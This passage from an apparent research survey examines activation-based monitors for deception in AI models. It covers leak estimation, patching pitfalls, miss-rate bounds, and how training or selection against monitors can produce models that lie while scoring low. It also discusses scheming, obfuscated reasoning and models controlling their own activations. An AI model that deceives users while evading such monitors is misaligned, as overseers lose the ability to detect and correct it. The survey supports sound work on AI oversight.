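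Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander (2020), in *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions*, show how badly an estimate of mutual information can fail without assumptions. In their example, two quantities are independent except during a rare event, when one copies the other to a huge number of decimal places. A sample will probably miss the event, yet the mutual information can be arbitrarily large. For a yes/no concept, the missing information is small when averaged over all inputs, but the monitor might fail during exactly that rare event. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, described a similar one-sided problem. Data can support the claim that a distribution has at least three peaks, but generally can't support an upper limit on the number of peaks without assumptions.

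Researchers do have estimators that they describe as upper bounds. The one in *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020) uses a model q of the free part given the concept:

E[log q(R|C)] over real pairs − E[log q(R|C)] over randomly re-paired ones

If q is the true conditional distribution, this difference is never below I(C;R). In practice q is a fitted neural network, and the difference can fall below that. If the network learns no relationship between C and R, it gives R the same probability whatever C is. The two averages then cancel, and the estimate is zero even if there is a leak. Cheng and colleagues prove that the bound still holds if q is closer to the true joint distribution than to one in which C and R are independent, but checking this requires the true distribution. The mutual-information penalty in the earlier bird experiments has the same form, so a low value there may also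 mean only that the auxiliary network learned poorly.

The auditor might instead test for a leak without measuring its size, by checking whether C and R are independent given K. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that how well this can be tested depends heavily on the form of K. If K takes discrete values, such as "alarm" and "no alarm", the auditor can split the data by K and test independence within each group. Suitable tests control the false-positive rate and will detect any dependence given enough samples, but nobody can say in advance how many are needed.

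Testing is much harder if all the variables are continuous. Shah and Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) that a test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every independent case also has at most a 5% chance of detecting any dependent one. Sutherland shows that relaxing the false-alarm requirement helps only partly, because some dependent cases still go almost entirely undetected however large the sample is. The dependence can lie in digits of the score too fine for the test to resolve. An operator who acts only on alarms has the easier problem, and can test C against R among the inputs that the monitor passed.

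*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019), a computer security paper, gives similar advice. It estimates the smallest error an adversary could make when guessing a secret once from a system's output. On one synthetic system, a method that compares each output with its nearest neighbours needed 333 examples to converge, while frequency counts needed 35,016. On a system designed to mislead the nearest-neighbour method, counting converged faster. No estimator is best on every system, so the paper recommends running several. For an auditor, this means trying several kinds of reader and reporting the results of all of them.

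### Editing the free part

Even a proven leak may not affect the model's behaviour. To test whether it does, the auditor can run the model on an honest input and a deceptive one, then copy the free part of the deceptive activation into the honest run while keeping the honest run's score. If the model now deceives its user, the free part seems able to cause deception on its own. The Sidechannel Independence Score is based on a related edit.

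That conclusion can be wrong. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a small network that is easy to adapt to a monitor. Let x be 1 for deceptive inputs and 0 for honest ones, and let the network have three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃

Let h₃ be the supervised score. The output depends entirely on it, because h₁ has no connection to the output and h₂ is always zero, so this monitor has no bypass. An auditor searching the free part for an influential direction chooses the one that raises h₁ and h₂ equally. On an honest input, both are 0. Copying the component along this direction from a deceptive input sets both to 0.5, and the output jumps from 0 to 1 while the score stays at 0. The output changes because the edit activates h₂, which the network never uses, so the auditor could wrongly conclude that the monitor has a bypass.

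Copying the whole free part would have avoided the mistake, because it sets h₁ to 1 and leaves h₂ at 0, so the output does not change. The same contrast appears in a real language model. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching one misleading direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference between two answers by 46.7%, while the corresponding figure for patching the whole layer was −8%. Researchers disagree about how common and how serious such cases are, and some argue that the effects can still be meaningful. For an auditor, a dormant route is at least a warning that further training could bring it into use, but it isn't evidence that the current model bypasses the monitor.

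Edits often create activations that the model would not normally produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this across a wide range of methods and notes that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. The resulting change in output may be harmless, or it may come from circuits that ordinary inputs never reach. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags an edited activation if its distance from the normal average exceeds 2, after scaling each direction by how much it usually varies. This would catch the edit above, because h₂ hardly ever varies. But the threshold has to grow with the number of dimensions, because an ordinary draw from a Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions lies about 64 from the average on this scale.

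*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests whether such detectors work by adding to real models pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. This establishes which edits succeed by the wrong route, so each detector can be scored against a known answer.

An auditor who has found a genuine miss, such as an input on which the model deceived its user with a score of 0.03, can run a test that is much easier to interpret. The auditor pairs that input with a similar honest one that has nearly the same score, then swaps the free parts of the two activations. Each hybrid closely resembles an activation the model produced. If the deception moves with the free part, the small difference in score was not responsible. Without a genuine miss, the auditor has never seen the model combine a low score with a deceptive free part, so it is hard to know how much the model's output in that state means.

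### Counting misses

The operator mainly wants to know how often the monitor fails, and a sample can bound that without any theory of where information sits. Suppose the true miss rate is p. The chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Zero misses in 300 trials support a miss rate below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a miss. If there is a single miss, supporting the 1% claim takes about 475 trials instead of about 300.

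A test with no misses doesn't rule out a small miss rate. A monitor that misses one case in 300 will still get through 300 trials without a miss about 37% of the time.

Each trial must be an input on which the behaviour occurs. If a model deceives its users in one conversation in 1,000, finding 300 natural examples means checking about 300,000 conversations with some other reliable method of recognising deception. Most evaluators will construct examples instead, and the bound then covers only inputs like those. Trials must also be independent, and 300 paraphrases of one scenario may be worth little more than a single trial. If the 300 trials consist of 30 from each of ten situations, finding no misses supports a bound of only about 10% on the miss rate in any one situation. Earlier trials no longer count once someone retrains the monitor on its misses or changes the model it monitors.

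### Claims a safety argument could use

*Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal safety argument for a concept-based traffic-sign classifier that helps a car recognise construction zones. The argument divides the claim that the system is safe into smaller goals and attaches evidence to each. For example, the requirement to detect roadwork signs is split into separate requirements to detect a white background, a red border, a triangular shape and a construction symbol.

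They also counted how often the concepts and the label were all correct. Of 12,630 test images, 12,288 had every concept and the label right, and 285 had errors in both. The other 57 had the right label but at least one wrong concept. Some of these errors are probably harmless, such as a red border wrongly reported on an "end of speed limit" sign. But the label network was trained on predicted concepts, so it could also have learned to decode the concept network's regular mistakes. The count cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it is evidence that concepts and labels agree, but not of how the network reached its answer.

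For an activation monitor, each test would support claims of roughly this form:

| Test | If it finds something | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on the free part, with controls | The free part holds at least this much information about the concept | Readers of these kinds, at these layers, did not find it, though they did find planted signals above a stated strength |
| Independence test on inputs the monitor passed | The free part can reveal the concept when the monitor is silent | Any dependence was too weak or too intricate for this test and sample |
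| Upper-bound estimate | The fitted model found a relationship | There is little information, provided that the fitted model is accurate |
| Exchange of whole free parts at a fixed low score | The free part can change the behaviour on these inputs | The exchange did not change the behaviour on these inputs |
| Misses among n independent cases | The monitor fails at about this rate | The miss rate is below about 3/n under the sampled conditions |

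Only the last row bounds the miss rate, so an argument for relying on the monitor should start there. For example, if the monitor caught all 3,000 independently sampled false test reports, its miss rate on such reports is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. The other tests can then help an operator judge whether that bound applies more widely. If a nonlinear probe easily finds deception in the free part when the score is low, the operator has a specific reason to doubt that the 0.1% bound will hold for a new kind of task.

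## Concept monitors under optimization pressure

A bound on a monitor's miss rate can go out of date when further training changes the model, or when selection changes which models or outputs reach users. How quickly this happens depends on what the process rewards, and in particular on whether it favours a model that lacks the monitored behaviour over one that has the behaviour while the monitor gives a low reading.

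| Pressure | What earns reward | Does the reward favour absence over a low reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Training for the task alone | Task performance | No, because it ignores the monitor |
| Training with the monitor's score in the objective | Task performance and a low score | No, because both kinds of model get a low score |
| Choosing among models or outputs by the score | A low score | No, but choosing does not create new cases that the monitor misses |
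| A model's own influence over its activations | Whatever goal the model pursues | No, and it favours a low reading if the behaviour serves the goal |

### Training for the task alone

Ordinary training can make a model rely on a side path, as it did with the bird classifiers, even though it gives the model no reason to avoid a monitor. It can also make a probe useless by moving the concept to another direction. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that the performance of probes fitted to small language models fell to near chance after the models trained for another 1,500 steps.

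The information had moved but not disappeared. Dingeto paired activations from the earlier and later versions of each model and fitted a map between them,

h_old ≈ A h_new + b

Mapping the new model's activations h_new to A h_new + b requires no concept labels, and it restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. An old probe with weights w can then be used on the new model as another linear probe, because w·(A h_new + b) equals (Aᵀw)·h_new + w·b. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance. Dingeto cites concurrent work that found the same drift and repair in models with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

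Fine-tuning a model after validating its probe can therefore make the probe unreliable, even if nobody rewards low probe scores. If the scores happen to shift downwards, the probe will raise fewer alarms, which looks like an improvement in the model's behaviour. Retesting the probe on labelled examples after every update would reveal the problem.

### Putting the score in the objective

Goodhart's law says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The best-known example in language models involves reward models, networks that predict human ratings and supply the reward for training another model. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) says that 2023 research on reward-model overoptimization distinguished a proxy's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs from the behaviour of a model trained to satisfy it. An activation monitor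 is more exposed to this problem than a reward model that reads only text, because training can change the trained model's activations as well as its text.

Goodhart's law does not predict how a model will change. Suppose a coding agent gains 0.2 in reward by falsely reporting that the tests passed, and training subtracts 3 whenever the monitor catches it. The agent could keep lying and get caught, become honest, or keep lying while the monitor's score stays low. The third option earns the most reward, 0.2 compared with 0 for honesty. But training tends to find solutions close to where it starts. A crude way to represent this is to subtract β for each unit of distance from the original model. Suppose the honest solution is 3 units away and the low-scoring lie is 4.

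| β | Lies and is caught | Honest | Lies with a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.8 | −0.3 | **−0.2** |
| 0.5 | −2.8 | **−1.5** | −1.8 |
| 1.0 | **−2.8** | −3.0 | −3.8 |

When change is easy, the agent learns to lie while keeping its monitor score low. At the middle setting, it becomes honest because honesty is easier to reach, although the reward still slightly favours lying. When change is too hard, the agent stays as it is. The distances are invented, and nobody knows how to measure them in advance for a real model.

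Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a similar argument in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Gradient descent, the standard training method, generally finds the solution that is easiest to learn. A monitor therefore has to be very robust if the model can do well only by defeating it, but if an acceptable alternative exists, defeating the monitor only has to be harder than learning that alternative. Experiments have produced both outcomes. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that the result depended on the detector's accuracy, the regularization and the training algorithm. Zhou and Tao found equally low readings in models with little bad behaviour and models with a lot of it.

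*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* works out how favourable the odds must be to justify training against the monitor. A scheming model, or schemer, pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Let a be the probability that a training process produces an aligned model, d the probability that it produces a schemer the monitor can detect, and u the probability that it produces one the monitor can't. Training against the monitor removes the detectable schemers. If it does nothing else, their probability is divided between the other two outcomes in proportion, and u rises to u/(a + u). With a = 60%, d = 30% and u = 10%, the chance of an aligned model rises to 86%, but the chance of an undetectable schemer rises to 14%.

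The hope is that training also teaches the model something general about honesty. Let g be the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers. The new probability of an undetectable schemer is then u/(u + ga). This is no higher than u if u + ga is at least 1, and since a + d + u = 1, the condition is

g ≥ 1 + d/a

In the example, g must be at least 1.5. A large d raises this minimum, so frequent alarms across separately trained models are a reason to be more cautious about training on the monitor, even though they also provide more examples to learn from.

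The framework is useful mainly because it shows which quantity is missing. It proposes estimating g by training against some monitors and testing with others whose errors are unrelated, but one commenter doubts that enough such monitors exist. The post replies that training may still be reasonable for frequent failures that do little harm individually, such as sandbagging, because developers learn little from seeing the same failure again.

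### Choosing by the score

Selection can be analysed more exactly. Suppose that 10% of candidates are bad, and that a monitor flags 95% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 5 bad and 855 good ones pass, so 0.6% of those that pass are bad. If pressure cuts detection to 50%, 50 bad ones pass, and the figure rises to 5.5%. The general rule is

odds of bad after passing = odds before × P(pass | bad) / P(pass | good)

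The alarm rate alone does not show whether the monitor has become worse or the candidates have improved. The monitor flags 14% of candidates at first and 9.5% after detection falls. It would also flag 9.5% if detection had stayed at 95% and the share of bad candidates had halved to 5%. In that case, only 0.3% of the candidates that pass would be bad, about a twentieth of the share when detection falls. An operator needs labelled bad cases to distinguish the two.

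The central point of *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) is that selection does not by itself reduce detection. In its example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, and only 10% of them work. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but any misaligned model that fails is very close in weight space to one that passes. If the developer penalises failure during training, the final model will probably pass whether or not it is aligned, so the chance that it is aligned stays at about 10%. If the developer uses the test only after training, discards each model that fails and tries another idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. This would take between five and six attempts on average.

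The 50% figure depends on the attempts being independent, which commenters questioned. Suppose it is equally likely that a fifth of the ideas work or that none do. On average, 10% of the ideas still work, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass in either case. The model that passes has a 69% chance of being aligned if a fifth of the ideas work and no chance if none do, so the overall chance is about 35%. Each failure is evidence that none of the ideas work, and a developer who ignores the failures will trust the final pass too much.

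The risk also depends on whether the developer accepts any score below a threshold or looks for the lowest score. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad and scores lower than every good output. A developer who takes the first output that passes will get a bad one about 0.1% of the time, compared with 63% for a developer who generates 1,000 outputs and keeps the lowest-scoring one. MacDermott acknowledges that developers usually push validation scores as high as they can and let earlier scores guide their next attempt, though he expects this to remain much safer than gradient descent.

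*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that training on a test can still be the better choice if it reduces the share of bad models by more than it weakens the test. In the trust calculation, a monitor that detects 50% of bad candidates gives the same final result as one that detects 95% if training cuts the share of bad candidates from 10% to about 1.1%. That is a large drop to expect from training on one monitor, and the weakened monitor would be a poor way to confirm it.

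### Training a model to stay readable

The objectives discussed so far reward a low score. An alternative is to reward a correct one. Dingeto's method, called RECAP, trains a language model together with small linear classifiers, or heads, that read its activations at one layer. The model and the heads jointly minimise

L_LM + w L_heads

where L_LM is the ordinary error in predicting text, L_heads is the heads' error in reporting specified content, and w sets the balance. The correct answers come from outside the model. When the content is present, a head that gives it a probability of 0.03 incurs a loss of 3.5 nats, and one that gives it 0.97 incurs a loss of 0.03. Unlike a penalty on alarms, this objective does distinguish a model without the content from one whose monitor reads low, at least on the labelled examples.

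The heads can't serve as evidence, because the model and the heads could learn an encoding that works only between them. Dingeto therefore fitted new probes after training and based every reported result on them.

The first tests used small transformers trained on synthetic stories. Each story introduced a name, a place and an object before the point where the heads read the activation, and an activity and an ending after it. In all five runs across this and a similar set of stories, new probes read the earlier items with 100% accuracy, and the error in predicting text rose by only 0.001 nats. As expected, the heads could not decode the later items, because the model had not yet processed them.

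Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on ordinary text. The heads had to identify which of a set of common content words had appeared in the recent text.

| Words covered | Added prediction error | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 64 | 0.010 nats | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | 0.14–0.20 nats | 0.97–0.99 |

The drop in performance with 64 words was too small to distinguish from zero. The drop with 512 words was substantial, but those runs also gave the heads' loss ten times as much weight, so the number of words is not the only possible cause. The activation has 768 dimensions, which may not leave much room for 512 separately readable words and everything else the model has to represent.

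An earlier version with 512 words shows why the independent probes were necessary. Its heads reached a low loss, but new probes found nothing readable. Most of the words were absent from most passages, so the heads could do well by always predicting "absent". For a word present in 1% of passages, a constant guess of 1% has a loss of only 0.056 nats. Giving present and absent cases equal weight raises the loss of the best constant guess to 0.69 nats, so the heads can no longer reach a low loss this way. Deception is also rare in ordinary data, so a head trained to detect it could fail in the same way.

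The readability did not last without the heads. When Dingeto fine-tuned the model on text prediction alone, the AUROC of new probes fell from about 0.99 to 0.84 within 250 steps and to 0.80 by step 2,000, close to the level of a model that had never had heads. This loss is more serious than the drift described earlier because refitting the probes did not prevent it. Applying the heads' loss on every tenth step kept the AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90. To keep a concept readable, a developer would therefore have to maintain the extra objective through every later stage of training.

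Dingeto also used the probes to check a second model's written explanations of activations. On the synthetic stories, the second model made 733 false claims about items that the original activation could have contained. The probes flagged 27 of them and were too uncertain to judge most of the rest. With the RECAP model, none of the 1,200 comparable claims was false, and the probes could verify all of them. On Pythia, the probes ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965 with RECAP and 0.823 without it.

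RECAP made the chosen content easier to read, but words outside the chosen set were no easier to read than in the ordinary model. RECAP also does not show whether the model uses the content that the heads read. In one check, changing the activation that the heads read barely affected the model's behaviour. Dingeto notes that a model could route its computation around the monitored part. RECAP's loss rewards one readable copy of the content and does not penalise a second copy elsewhere, so it leaves the free capacity as large as before.

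The labels are a further obstacle for a deception monitor, as they were with Steerling. On deceptive inputs that the labels miss, RECAP would train the head to report that deception is absent. RECAP is still the most promising method in this section, because a monitor can work with an accurate readable copy of the concept even if the model acts on a different copy. It has not yet been tested on a concept like deception or on a large model.

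### Monitors kept out of training

Developers can also use a monitor to improve the training data without giving the model the monitor's score. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) tested this with a method called SOLiD. A linear probe scores pairs of truthful and deceptive responses. Flagged responses go to an expensive reviewer who reliably prefers the truth, and the rest go to a cheap reviewer who can fall for a plausible lie. The reviewers' preferences train a reward model, which then trains the language model. The probe affects the reward only through these preferences, so training puts less pressure on the model to change the activations the probe reads.

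With a probe set to detect 99% of lies in the training data, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses in the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) to 14% in the largest (405 billion). The trend is encouraging, but even 14% is high. If the probe had still caught 99% of lies after training, at most 1% of responses could have been undetected lies. Instead, it missed at least 14% of the lies the largest model told after training. The lies that remain after training are evidently harder for the probe to detect than those in the original data, even though the model never received the probe's score.

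A version that needs less compute simply rejects flagged responses. It performed almost as well as long as false alarms were rare, which happened only when the probe's training data matched the task. At a detection rate of 90%, a matched probe flagged 0.3% of honest responses from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Probes trained on other deception datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. In these tests the lie was always identifiable from the conversation, so a monitor that reads text would have done better than the probe. The results therefore don't show how well the method works when the text doesn't reveal the lie, which is where activation monitors are most needed.

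A stricter policy is to reserve a monitor entirely for evaluation. Its value depends on whether it fails on the same cases as the monitor used in training. In the trust calculation, after detection has fallen to 50%, 5.5% of the candidates that pass the first monitor are bad. Adding a reserved monitor that catches 95% of bad candidates and flags 5% of good ones would lower that share to 0.3%, if the two monitors' errors are independent. A reserved monitor that misses every bad candidate the first one misses, and flags the same good ones, would leave the share at 5.5%. Two linear probes fitted to the same data at the same layer would probably be closer to the second case.

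Nanda expects that a developer who trains against a frozen probe could probably fit a new one to the finished model. He is more worried about methods that refit the probe regularly during training, because they put pressure on every readable form of the concept and not just on one direction. He presents these guesses as questions for research. In the discussion under his post, one participant argues that a developer who trains on written reasoning can still check the activations, but one who trains on activations has nothing further upstream to check. Nanda replies that activations support many kinds of monitor, and that nonlinear probes or other tools may still work when linear probes fail.

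The discussion also raises reward models as a precedent, since a reward model is essentially a linear probe on a network's final activations, and training with reward models has not obviously ruined interpretability. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the probe usually uses the reward model's own activations, not those of the language model being trained. Training the language model therefore changes the text the reward model receives but not the network being probed.

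More is known about keeping monitors of written reasoning, or chain of thought, out of training. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended that developers, all else equal, prefer not to train this reasoning to look good. But Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the reasoning of several Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, to the training signal. One of these errors went unnoticed for a long time. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that reasoning can become less informative even when training rewards only the final output, and proposed two ways to reduce the effect. Activation monitors may respond differently, but leaving a monitor's score out of the training objective may not prevent training from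 affecting the monitor.

### A model's control over its own activations

The last kind of pressure comes from the model itself and doesn't require a developer to reward low scores. A model pursuing a goal that the monitor obstructs might change its own activations while it works, if it has the ability. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) measured this ability in 25 open-weight models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. The models copied neutral sentences while following instructions about an unrelated concept, such as bread. For each concept, the researchers computed a direction in the residual stream and measured how far the activations moved along it.

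A single score combines six abilities, including raising or lowering a concept, setting its strength, timing it within a sentence and confining it to one layer. It ranges from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control). The models scored between 0.059 and 0.538, with no clear relation to size. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, scored highest, and newer models in most families scored lower than older ones.

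Nearly all the models could raise or lower a concept's strength in steps, and most could reduce it to about the level it had without any instruction. They controlled timing less precisely, and none could confine a change to a chosen layer. This last failure limits every model's total score, because under the scoring formula a model that was perfect on the other five abilities but at chance on this one would score only about 0.78. The researchers also used the best model tested to set the scale for three of the abilities, so the scores are better for comparing these models than for judging how dangerous any of them is.

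Nobody had trained the models for this. In two Olmo models with public training snapshots, the score rose from 0.09–0.23 early in pretraining to about 0.38 by the end of it, then to about 0.40 and 0.42 after the later stages. Gemma 3 27B also kept the ability while solving algebra problems, but the ability weakened as the problems got harder and was no longer clearly present on the hardest ones.

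The study counts a model as hiding a concept if it was told to suppress the concept and the monitor fails to report it. This is a weak test of bypass, because copying a neutral sentence doesn't require the concept. If the model stopped representing bread, for example, a low reading was correct. A stronger test would use a task that the model can complete only by using the concept. The concepts were also simple and harmless, and Kowalski and colleagues suggest that deception might be more widely distributed and therefore harder to control.

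They recommend measuring this ability in each new generation of models but not training models against the benchmark, because training could hide the ability without removing it. They also suggest placing monitors where control is weak. Control was concentrated in the later half of the network, so a probe on an earlier layer might be harder for a model to influence, if the concept is already readable there.
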